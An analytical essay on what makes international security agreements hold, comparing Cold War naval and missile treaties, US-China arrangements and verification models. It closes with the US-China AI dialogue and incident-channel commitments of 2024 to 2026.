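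The leaders of the American and Soviet navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement at the Moscow summit in May 1972. It consists largely of rules about manoeuvres. Ships must keep far enough apart to avoid a collision, and must not get in the way of a formation or of a carrier launching aircraft. A ship spying on another must keep its distance and avoid "embarrassing" it, which means hampering its movements. Crews may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards a passing ship or light up its bridge, and pilots may not perform aerobatics overhead. In 1973 the two sides extended the ban on mock attacks to each other's civilian ships.

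Captains have to announce their movements using international signals, and within a year the navies had added their own code. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft. Complaints go through the naval attachés in the two capitals, and the navies meet once a year to discuss them. None of this affected the size of either fleet or its weapons, according to a summary from the Federation of American Scientists, and both navies could go on spying.

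### Witnesses instead of inspectors

The agreement had no inspectors and hardly needed any, because a navy that harasses a ship wants the crew to notice. The captain could see the other ship, identify it and photograph what it did, which companies robbed by hackers can seldom do. The captain also did not have to prove a motive, since aiming guns at a ship broke the rule regardless of intent.

Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. He takes the figures from an article by a retired American admiral and does not say what counted as an incident. The size of the drop also depends on the starting year, because the number had already fallen in late 1968 and 1969, without an agreement, before rising again in 1970. Improving relations might have reduced incidents between the two navies even without the agreement.

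But the improvement continued after relations worsened again. In 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the Arab-Israeli war without a serious incident. In 1985, after years of bad relations, US Navy Secretary John Lehman said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. He had little reason to flatter the Soviet Union, because he was building up a fleet to fight it.

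The responses to complaints are better evidence than the totals. Lehman said in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next yearly meeting "and those practices stopped". The Soviets complained about how American aircraft approached their bombers, and the Americans changed their procedures. Later in 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships harassed the Americans and Japanese who were searching for the wreckage. According to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016), the United States protested under the agreement and the harassment stopped.

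The navies kept these discussions private, which made it easier to admit fault. The Americans stamped their papers "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY". At a review in the mid-1980s, a Soviet admiral admitted that a Soviet pilot had broken the rules and said the pilot would be punished.

The meetings also continued when relations were bad. In April 1980, four months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, Washington accused Soviet forces of breaking the agreement six times in eight days around the USS Harlan County, an American ship. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow that May. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts how a Pentagon legal adviser argued against postponement because Moscow might claim that the agreement had lapsed, and because the review was the proper place to seek redress. The delegation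 went but declined the lavish entertainment outside the capital. This annoyed the Soviet hosts, who kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

The Americans delayed the 1985 meeting by six months after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany. U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* (2017) records that the two navies were still meeting in July 2017, three years after Russia annexed Crimea.

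The best-known lapse came in 1988, when Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea. The Americans had entered Soviet territorial waters to assert a right of passage, and the agreement covered only the high seas. The agreement worked in waters where each government accepted that the other's ships had a right to be there.

### Counting and destroying missiles

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required much more. The two governments promised to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and never to build or test any again. Missiles can be hidden indoors, so this treaty did need inspectors.

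Each side first gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and support equipment, with their locations and dimensions. In July and August 1988, inspectors from both countries checked the lists on site and recorded 7,681 items, according to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists. They then watched the destruction. Soviet crews blew up their missiles, while American crews fired the rocket motors with the missiles fixed in place. By the end of May 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

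Each side could also inspect listed sites at short notice. NTI's *INF Treaty* gives the yearly quotas, which started at 20 and fell to 10, allowing 185 visits in total over 13 years. Each country also kept monitors permanently outside one of the other's former missile factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. The Soviet SS-25, which the treaty allowed, looked from the outside like the banned SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, since the two missiles carried different warheads (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

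The right to inspect ended on schedule in May 2001. After that, each side relied on satellites and other intelligence.

### How Russia got around the treaty

US intelligence believes that Russia began secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s. Daniel Coats, then director of national intelligence, explained the method in November 2018 (*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*). The INF Treaty let a country test a missile from a fixed launcher at any range, as long as it meant to put the missile on ships or aircraft. Russia tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Each test looked legal on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile, ground-launched missile with a banned range.

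Inspectors or satellites could measure most of what the treaty limited. But this exception depended on intent, as the 2015 pledge does, and Russia used it as cover.

Longer inspections might not have helped. The monitors at Votkinsk had been watching a ballistic missile plant, but a different organization, Novator, developed the 9M729. Inspectors could visit only listed sites. American intelligence found the missile anyway. Press reports date the first suspicions to 2008, and the United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and accused it publicly in July 2014.

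Five years of argument followed. The treaty had created a commission to handle such disputes, but it could not impose a ruling on either party. It met in November 2016 and December 2017 without reaching a resolution. Russia denied the charge, asked how the Americans had detected the supposed violation, and accused them of other violations, including missile defence launchers in Romania that it said could fire banned missiles. Russia did not acknowledge that the 9M729 existed until Washington published its name in late 2017, and then said its maximum range was less than 480 kilometres.

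In January 2019 Russian diplomats offered to show the missile and demonstrate its range if the Americans would do something similar with the launchers in Romania. The United States insisted that Russia destroy the missile, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). The United States suspended its participation on 2 February, Russia did the same, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August. The United States had based its finding of a breach largely on secret evidence, but NATO's foreign ministers had endorsed it.

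Detecting the missile did not make Russia give it up. Complaints had often stopped harassment at sea because the Soviet navy gained little from it, but Russia wanted these missiles. In 2007 President Putin had suggested reconsidering the treaty because other countries were acquiring weapons that the treaty denied Russia. The United States could threaten to withdraw, but withdrawal would also free Russia to build as many of the missiles as it liked. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* reports that in 2025 Russia cancelled its self-declared moratorium on deploying such missiles.

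The treaty's ending supports the view of Downs and his co-authors that deep promises need strong enforcement, though the treaty had earlier seemed to contradict it. Still, the treaty removed 2,692 missiles and kept Russia from testing new ones for roughly twenty years. It probably changed more than the 2015 pledge did, even if China kept that pledge in full.

### The Chinese copy

In the 1990s, American negotiators borrowed much of the 1972 agreement for one with China, but avoided its name because it reminded them of the Cold War. The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998 set up private yearly talks that the two sides would take turns hosting. It is also legally binding, so legal force cannot explain why it did worse than the 1972 agreement. The missing parts came later, according to Winkler's article for the U.S. Naval Institute.

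| Feature | United States and Soviet Union | United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Private yearly review | 1972 | 1998 |
| Special signals between ships | Within a year of signing | 2014, through a code endorsed by 21 navies |
| List of dangerous acts at sea | 1972 | 2014 |
| Rules for encounters in the air | 1972 | 2015 |

Dangerous encounters continued throughout. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for eleven days. In March 2009 five Chinese vessels surrounded the USNS Impeccable, a surveillance ship. Two of them tried to snag the cable it was towing, then stopped in front of it, forcing an emergency stop. Both incidents came before the detailed rules of 2014 and 2015, but in 2023 a Chinese fighter flew dangerously close to an American bomber. There is no public count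 to compare with the 100 and 40 incidents of the 1970s, and most Chinese interceptions pass without trouble.

Redden and Saunders argued in 2012 that the existing rules for ships were good enough, and that China sometimes chose not to follow them. China objects to American surveillance within 200 nautical miles of its coast, in what most countries regard as international waters. It harasses American ships and aircraft there, hoping the added risk will lead the United States to stop the missions. A Chinese officer told American counterparts that his side cared about the safety of its people, "but we care about national security more". Appeals to safety are unlikely to persuade a government that is creating the danger on purpose.

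By 1970 Soviet ships were spying off the American coast, where they were as easy to harass as American ships near Russia. Both navies wanted to keep spying, so both gained from restraint. In 2012 China, by contrast, had much less surveillance of its own to protect. Redden and Saunders thought this might change within 10 to 15 years as its navy grew. In *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia*, Anthony, Su and Saalman (2023) expected Chinese warships to appear more often in European waters, which would give Beijing more reason to want protection from harassment.

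Much of the harassment also came from vessels that a navy-to-navy agreement does not cover. Pedrozo, who had advised the Pentagon during the talks with China, wrote that civilian maritime agencies carried out the overwhelming majority of it between 2005 and 2009. Cargo ships and fishing boats sometimes took part. He opposed a closer copy of the 1972 agreement partly for this reason, and partly because he thought it would give China's navy a status it had not earned.

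Winkler adds that the two governments now publicize each other's misconduct, which makes it unlikely that a Chinese admiral would admit to bad flying. He also notes that only the defence ministries signed the agreements with China, and suggests a new one between the two governments as a whole. The publicity may well matter. Who signs looks less important, since Xi announced the 2015 pledge himself and the accompanying dialogue still lapsed two years later.

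### The call China did not take

The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a secure line, the Defense Telephone Link, since 2008. It has worked at least once in a tense moment. According to War on the Rocks, a military affairs website, General Mark Milley, then the top American officer, used it in autumn 2020 to assure his Chinese counterpart that President Trump would not manufacture a crisis before the election.

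On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. Washington said it was for surveillance, and Beijing said it was a weather balloon that had gone astray. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Philstar's *China refused call with Pentagon chief on day of balloon downing* (2023) reports that China declined. The Hindu quotes a Chinese defence ministry spokesman as explaining that the United States had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for dialogue. The call did not take place because the Chinese side did not want it, not because of any fault in the line.

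China has often suspended talks during a political crisis to show displeasure. It cut back contacts after NATO bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after the 2001 collision. When Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China halted several military and law enforcement dialogues, including the maritime safety talks, as well as talks on climate change. In November 2023, Xi agreed to reopen the military channels. By contrast, American officials considered postponing a review in 1980 because of Afghanistan, but decided that a crisis was when they most needed one.

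Kimmel, a former American diplomat, warned before the September 2026 summit that a hotline for AI incidents could go unused in the same way. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that US officials announced such a channel just before the leaders met. Critics had raised much the same doubt about the hotline attached to the 2015 pledge.

### Why Beijing distrusts the phone

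Chinese defence scholars fear that having a way to calm crises encourages the other side to take more risks, according to the U.S. Army War College's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines*. Pacific Forum (2022), a research institute in Honolulu, finds the same suspicion in China's military, which sees American proposals for new channels as an excuse for provocative activity near China's coast. The suspicion has some basis, because Washington wants the channels partly so that it can continue its patrols safely, while China wants the patrols to end.

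RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, suggests that China is also reluctant partly because talking about how to make the patrols safer might look like accepting them. It also cites a 2020 Chinese military text that advises turning an unavoidable crisis to political advantage. An officer following that advice may think that taking the call early gives away the initiative, especially if he believes the Americans caused the crisis. Pacific Forum adds that Beijing may stall until it has settled its own position. These are mostly foreign analysts' readings of Chinese thinking, and the ministry's public explanation in 2023 mentioned only the atmosphere.

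China uses hotlines when it sees a benefit. Its army has lines to Indian forces along their disputed border, which local commanders can use to keep clashes from spreading, according to the Jamestown Foundation. The Institute for Security and Technology (2024), an American think tank, finds that when China is worried about escalation, it usually prefers private, direct messages between governments. If so, it may have refused the balloon call partly because it did not expect the incident to lead to fighting.

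## Which features went with compliance

Almost any single explanation fits two or three of the agreements described so far, but comparing the cases at least rules out the simplest ones. For example, the 1972 naval agreement had exact rules and worked, but Wassenaar's lists are even more exact and have still disappointed many of its members.

| Agreement | Specificity | Monitoring | Reciprocity | Response to breach | Updating | Domestic implementation | Outside pressure | Outcome |
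|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 US-China pledge | Low | Weak | On paper only | None | No rule | Unclear | Strong | Disputed; detected hacking fell, mostly before signing, and later returned |
| Wassenaar control lists | High | Weak | Weak | None | By consensus | Uneven | Little | Most members apply the lists; Russia blocks important additions |
| BWC declarations | Medium | Weak | Weak | None | By consensus | Often weak | Little | About 60 percent file; the Soviet forms were false |
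| 1972 US-Soviet naval agreement | High | Strong | Strong | Complaints and a yearly review | If both agree | Strong | Little | Mostly kept |
| 1987 missile treaty | High, with one gap | Strong until 2001, then moderate | Strong, later weaker | Talks, then withdrawal | If both agree | Strong | Some | Kept for about twenty years, then broken |
| 1998 US-China naval agreement | Low until 2014, then high | Strong | Weak | Yearly talks, sometimes suspended | If both agree | Partial | Little | Dangerous encounters continued |

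Several of these entries are debatable. Monitoring of the 2015 pledge is rated "weak" because the pledge forbids only theft meant to help companies. American intelligence agencies and private companies watch Chinese hackers closely, but the break-ins they see don't necessarily show whether a theft had that purpose. Mussington (2015), in *The Missing Compliance Framework in the 2015 U.S.-China Cybersecurity Agreement*, pointed out two months after the announcement that neither side was trying to verify it. The BWC forms are rated "medium" because they specify what to list, although members still disagree about whether filing is mandatory.

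The 1972 row has "little" outside pressure because the two navies' shared fear of a collision was not a penalty that one side could impose on the other. The missile treaty has "some" because NATO began deploying new American missiles in Europe in 1983, and the United States offered to trade them away. Reciprocity in that treaty was strong because both sides gave up the whole class of missiles, even though the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many as the United States. Reciprocity weakened as countries outside the treaty acquired such missiles and Russia began comparing itself with them.

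A pattern across the table's six agreements is weak evidence. Even if each of the seven features could only be present or absent, there would be 128 possible combinations. Most of the agreements are in the table because they were famous successes or well-known disappointments. Anyone who fills in the table also knows how each agreement turned out, and may be more likely to call a text vague if it failed. Changes within a single agreement are somewhat better evidence, because the parties and most of the text stay the same.

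### Specificity without witnesses

Wassenaar's lists are exact, which helps exporters and customs officers who want to obey the rules. The precision does little to expose a government that doesn't obey them, because members can't properly check how others apply the lists. Each government makes its own licensing decisions and reports only some of the results.

Better definitions would have helped the 2015 pledge even less. Mussington asked whether data about the running of critical infrastructure was protected or was a legitimate target for spies, and the two governments could have settled that in a sentence. But a clearer definition would not have let an American investigator see which Chinese office ended up with stolen files.

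Exact wording helped most in the 1972 agreement on conduct at sea, which named acts that the victim could see. The missile treaty also worked well where it limited objects that inspectors could count, but Russia got around it through the one exception that depended on how a country intended to use a missile. For drafters, naming acts or objects that others can observe probably matters more than adding detail.

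Even rules that name visible acts may not be enough. The US-China rules of 2014 and 2015 did this, but a Chinese fighter still flew dangerously close to an American bomber in 2023. The rules did not end such encounters. They may have made them rarer, but nobody has published counts from before and after the rules.

### Detection without a response

In 1961 Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, published an article asking what happens after a government detects a violation. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) recounts his argument that even very good inspectors will not deter a government that expects to absorb or avoid the reaction. Iklé also argued that it is not enough for the victim to restore the earlier military balance. He described the cheat's position in that case as "heads you lose, tails we're even",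 because a cheat who escapes notice comes out ahead and one who gets caught is no worse off than before.

The later history of the missile treaty fits this well. American intelligence found the banned missile, but after five years of argument Russia still had it. Something similar happened between the world wars. Downs and colleagues cite Robert Kaufman's conclusion that the United States missed most of Japan's breaches of the Washington Naval Treaty, and that domestic politics prevented an effective response to the ones it found.

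The 2015 case followed a similar sequence. FireEye's count of break-ins kept rising for seven months after Mandiant exposed the Chinese army's hackers in February 2013. Its long decline began only in mid-2014, around the time prosecutors brought charges. FireEye's numbers are too rough to be conclusive, but they are consistent with Iklé's argument that detection does not deter violations unless consequences follow.

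Detection did change Soviet behaviour when the United States made further agreements depend on correcting the violation. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a radar near Krasnoyarsk in breach of a treaty that limited missile defences. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, the United States told the Soviet Union that it would conclude no further strategic arms agreements until the breach was corrected in a way that Americans could verify. The Soviet Union eventually agreed to dismantle the radar. By then it badly wanted better relations with the West, which gave it more reason to comply.

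A response to a violation is harder to organize among many countries. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in making North Korea comply with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, and that East Asian governments cared little about Iraq. When a violation threatens only the violator's neighbours, other members have little reason to pay for sanctions. This may be another reason BWC members so rarely follow up on each other's forms.

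### What 224 studies found about enforcement

None of the six agreements specified a penalty, so comparing them can't show whether one would have helped. Steven Hoffman and colleagues examined that question with much more evidence in a 2022 review for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They collected every study they could find that measured the effects of a treaty among more than two countries, converted the results to a common statistical scale, and compared treaties in six fields. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarizes the review.

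Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* describes a review that started with about 24,000 records and found 224 suitable studies. About 82 of them gave enough detail for the statistical analysis, which covered 53 treaties. Treaties on trade and finance tended to have their intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. In those five fields, an enforcement mechanism, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

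This is the broadest evidence available for penalties, and it is consistent with Iklé's argument about detection. But none of the six agreements in the table would have qualified for the review, because four are between two countries and the other two are political commitments. Countries also chose whether to write penalties into their treaties. Those that did may have accepted penalties only because they already meant to comply, in which case the review overstates the effect of penalties. Or, as Downs and his co-authors would expect, they may have needed penalties because they were promising something difficult, in which case the review understates the effect. The averages can't show which bias is larger.

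The study's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed enforcement in advance as one of the comparisons to be made. This is one reason to take the result seriously, because the researchers did not just find the pattern by chance. The protocol counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement, however, whereas the later summary gives sanctions and expulsion as its examples. The results for transparency give drafters little reason to hope that publicity alone will count as enforcement.

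The review also found stronger effects when researchers measured them around the time of signing rather than years later. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiations themselves may influence governments. Another possibility is that governments behave well while others are watching and then relax. The 2015 pledge would fit either explanation, since hacking was at its lowest in the months around the summit and more worrying cases came later.

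### Why rivals refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals often can't safely admit inspectors, even when penalties depend on catching cheats. They reason that an inspector who sees enough to catch a cheat may also see enough to help an attacker.

Suppose a country has promised not to build a certain weapon. It would gain 30 units by building the weapon undetected, and lose 20 if its rival caught it and ended the deal. If the chance of getting caught is *p*, the country will keep its promise only if

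20*p* ≥ 30(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* has to be at least 60 percent. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.

The rival's satellites have a 20 percent chance of catching a cheat, and inspectors have to supply the rest. But the inspectors will also notice gaps in the radar cover and half-empty ammunition stores. If the deal is worth 10 units to the rival and the secrets its inspectors bring home are worth more than 10, the rival will do better to break the deal and exploit them. The inspected country knows this and will refuse any inspections that reveal so much. This limit on what inspections can reveal is the security requirement.

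How much the inspectors reveal depends on where the country would build the weapon.

| Chance of catching a cheat | Secrets exposed if the site is a separate factory | Secrets exposed if the site is a major military base |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (satellites only) | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 2 | 6 |
| 60% | 4 | 12 |
| 80% | 6 | 18 |

At the factory, inspections that catch a cheat 60 percent of the time expose secrets worth only 4, so both countries can accept them. At the base, the same inspections expose secrets worth 12. The most intensive inspections that the inspected country can safely allow there would catch a cheat only about 53 percent of the time, which is too low to deter cheating. The two countries therefore cannot make a deal, although both would be better off with one.

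Better satellites could save the deal by raising the chance of catching a violation to 60 percent without inspectors. Raising the penalty from 20 units to 30 would also work. A 50 percent chance of getting caught would then be enough, and inspections at the base would expose secrets worth 9. Heavier penalties can therefore replace some inspections, provided the country believes its rival will impose them.

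These numbers are invented. The original model also includes the cost of arming and the chance that a secret programme succeeds. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results hold when both countries can arm.

Their best historical example is Iraq in the 1990s. To be sure that Saddam Hussein had given up his weapons programmes, inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the security office that had hidden the programmes. The same office protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at these sites, even after it had suspended the programmes, and American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Between the world wars, Britain had reason to resist inspections of its forces because its stocks had run dangerously low. The minister in charge of the navy worried that foreigners would discover the "bareness of the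 cupboard".

The missile treaty shows that negotiators can sometimes design inspections that protect each side's secrets. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realized that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American factories. It replaced that proposal with narrower visits and a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

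Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures how large their cases were, so it is little help in judging how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Their account of the naval treaties is also slightly too simple. They argue that governments could limit warships without inspectors because spies could easily watch a shipyard, but spies could see a hull more easily than they could estimate its weight. Downs and colleagues report that the Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 percent.

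The trade-off still explains much of the monitoring column in the table. An American captain who photographed a Soviet destroyer's dangerous turn learned almost nothing that the Soviet navy wanted to hide, so monitoring at sea posed little security risk. In 2001 the United States objected to biological weapons inspections partly on the grounds that they would expose secret defensive work. To show that it was keeping the 2015 pledge, China would have had to prove that stolen designs had gone only to its navy. That would have meant opening its intelligence files, which no government would do. An inspection clause would therefore have produced no inspections, and it might have prevented the pledge altogether.

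Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral inspector who reports only whether a country is complying. Both sides would have to trust the inspector, but American spies reportedly infiltrated the UN inspection team in Iraq. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes devices that would check how data centres use their chips while keeping the models confidential, but much of that technology does not exist yet.

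### Restraint that only one side wanted

Reciprocity matches the outcomes better than any other column. The 1972 agreement was reciprocal and mostly held. Its Chinese copy had similar witnesses and, eventually, similar rules, but China had little surveillance of its own to protect and kept harassing American ships and aircraft. The missile treaty lost some of its reciprocity before Russia broke it. Wassenaar is a partial exception, since most members apply the lists even though they would lose almost none of the benefits of membership by ignoring them. That promise is fairly shallow, so they have little to gain by breaking it.

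The United States had nothing to withdraw under the 2015 pledge, so the real exchange took place outside the text. China offered restraint, and the United States held back sanctions. This arrangement was somewhat reciprocal for as long as the threat of sanctions lasted.

Trade agreements rely on the same logic. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* contrasts them with human rights treaties. Members of the World Trade Organization swap concessions, so each has a stake in whether the others comply, and a country can itself penalize a violation by taking back a tariff cut. A government that tortures its own citizens takes nothing from the other parties to a human rights treaty, and they would gain nothing by torturing theirs in return. This difference may explain why, as Poirier told Nautilus, trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had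 an enforcement mechanism.

The American licence exception of 2024 added some reciprocity to export controls, but it may not have achieved much. France, Britain, Canada and Italy had adopted their controls before it existed, so it could have persuaded them only if they knew it was coming.

### Updating the text and carrying it out

The Wassenaar Arrangement required consensus both before and after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, so the rule alone can't explain the deadlock that followed. The rule gave every member a veto, but this did limited harm until a member had a strong reason to use it.

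Regular reviews can help when the members broadly agree on the aim. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* describes how members of that treaty review its controls on ozone-destroying substances at least every four years, after expert panels report on the science and the available technology. They have amended the treaty five times. BWC members also meet for regular reviews, but any one of them can block a change, and they last changed their forms in 2011.

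An updating rule mainly affects whether a promise stays relevant as circumstances change, so it does little to explain why a government breaks a promise it has already made. How the government implements the promise at home is more directly connected to compliance. The admirals who negotiated the 1972 rules also commanded the captains who had to follow them, whereas the agreement with China left out the coast guard and fishing boats that did much of the harassing.

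More staff and training help governments that are willing to comply, such as small countries filing their first BWC declaration. They would not have made the Soviet Union comply, because it had plenty of officials and used them to write false declarations. International health rules also rely on self-reporting, and *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* notes that critics routinely question governments' yearly assessments of their own readiness because governments can manipulate them.

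### Before and after the pressure on China

Outside pressure fits the timing of the fall in Chinese hacking better than any other explanation. According to Mussington, American officials at the time also treated the threat of sanctions as a cause of the agreement, but they were not neutral judges of their own policy.

Detected hacking stayed low until at least May 2016, even though the immediate danger of sanctions had passed with the summit. The pledge may have been holding, but Xi's military reforms, a lingering fear of sanctions, or undetected break-ins could also explain this.

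The tariffs that the United States imposed on China in 2018, partly because of the hacking, did not visibly stop it. The threat of a penalty gives a country a reason to behave well. Once the penalty is imposed, that reason remains only if the country believes that behaving better would get the penalty lifted. China had little reason to believe this, because the United States had imposed the tariffs over many other complaints as well.

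Pressure also depends on allies acting together. Mussington worried in November 2015 that Britain's separate agreement with China, which seemed to be motivated more by trade than by concern about hacking, would encourage other Western countries to make their own agreements and weaken any joint response. Germany and Australia did make their own. But the 1972 agreement held without much outside pressure, so pressure is not essential when both sides want the same restraint.

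### Do interests explain everything?

A skeptic could argue that good design and compliance went together because the same interests produced both. On this reading, governments that want a promise to work write clear rules and accept monitoring, while governments that sign reluctantly insist on vague wording, so copying the design would achieve nothing. The Chinese version of the 1972 agreement looks like a good example. So does Wassenaar's consensus rule, which produced different results once Russia's interests had changed.

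Vaynman, who also co-wrote the work on inspections, adds some support in a 2026 book. She finds that adversaries who had relied on informal understandings tend to choose light monitoring when political change at home makes the future uncertain, while those who expected deception choose intensive verification. If she is right, the design of an agreement partly reflects how the parties felt about each other before they signed.

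The strongest reply comes from comparing two rules on oil pollution from tankers, the discharge limits and the later equipment rule. Mitchell's *Regime Design Matters* points out that both applied to the same countries over the same period, and that both gave owners a reason to cheat. Owners much preferred the discharge limits. Mitchell's case study, *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (1995), reports that the separate ballast tanks required by the equipment rule cost $5 million per ship and added $1,500 to each voyage, whereas careful handling under the discharge limits could save $17,000 a voyage in recovered oil. Yet owners complied far better with the equipment rule, which they would not have done if their interests had decided the matter.

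Any port could check for the equipment and detain a ship that lacked it, but a government usually needed an aircraft or patrol ship in the right place to catch an illegal discharge near the coast. For some discharges farther out, only the country where the tanker was registered could prosecute, and it might have little interest in doing so.

This is good evidence that design can matter, but tankers are easier to discipline than governments. Port authorities can detain a ship, but they can't detain a government agency such as China's Ministry of State Security. Interests also shaped the equipment rule, since shipping countries accepted it largely to avoid a more expensive American proposal for double hulls. Once interests and pressure had produced the rule, its design led even owners who disliked it to comply.

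*The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) notes that a treaty can attract countries already inclined to comply and still change what they do afterwards. Evidence that members were already inclined to comply therefore does not show that the treaty had no effect on them.

This helps explain Russia's conduct under the missile treaty. Russia's interests changed, and no clause could have prevented that. But for years it used the exception for fixed launchers as cover to avoid an open breach. Without that exception, Russia might still have built the missile, but it would have had to decide much earlier whether to give it up or visibly break the treaty.

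## What the United States and China have promised each other on AI

Between May 2024 and September 2026, the United States and China held one fruitless meeting about AI, agreed on a sentence about nuclear weapons, opened a dialogue and promised to set up an *incident channel*, a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, says that in November 2026 their leaders also reached an understanding about military decisions. All of these are political commitments, and the published wording of each fits in a short paragraph. Most require less of the two governments than the 2015 pledge did.

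### One failed meeting and one clear sentence

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start official talks on AI, and their delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recount in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and that the conversation drifted into politics and trade.

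The meeting produced no agreement. According to Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, the Americans wanted to discuss the most extreme dangers of AI, while the Chinese wanted the United States to lift its export controls. The agenda is in some doubt, since MacCarthy and Schonander say the meeting focused on military uses.

The clearest commitment in the series came six months later, when Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". A system that launches missiles by itself when it detects an attack would break this promise. But suppose a warning system reports incoming missiles and recommends a response, and the president has four minutes to decide. A human still gives the order, but readers could reasonably disagree about whether a human controls the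 decision.

MacCarthy and Schonander think the governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Each already believed it should keep humans in charge of its nuclear weapons, whatever the other did. The United States had stated much the same policy on its own in its 2022 review of nuclear strategy. For Washington at least, the promise was therefore shallow in the sense Downs and his co-authors meant. If neither government ever intended to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons, both will keep their word, but their compliance won't show whether they could keep a harder promise.

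The sentence may still be useful, because an officer in either country who wants to automate more of the nuclear command system now has to argue against something their own president said in public.

### A dialogue that began inside trade talks

Official talks did not resume until 2026, after the American company Anthropic announced its new model, Claude Mythos, on 7 April. Anthropic said that the model had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release it to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander consider the announcement the turning point. Anthropic gave selected organizations access so that they could repair their systems. By July there were 150 of them in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive had turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access.

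Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May. Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices, to make sure that "nonstate actors", such as criminals and terrorists, "don't get a hold of" powerful models. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, confirmed the format the leaders had agreed on, an "intergovernmental dialogue" about AI.

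The two governments also described the rest of the summit differently. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* compares their accounts and finds "a mutually useful ambiguity". Both called the result stability, but Washington promoted a set of deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine.

The first session took place in the United States in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations. China's commerce ministry announced it and described it as part of the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This arrangement was convenient because Bessent was already meeting Chinese officials about tariffs, but it means a tariff dispute could interrupt the AI talks. For this reason, most American analysts who favour a dialogue want to keep it separate from trade and export controls.

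### Two texts from September

Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its list of results on the last day, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both lists.

| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
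| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

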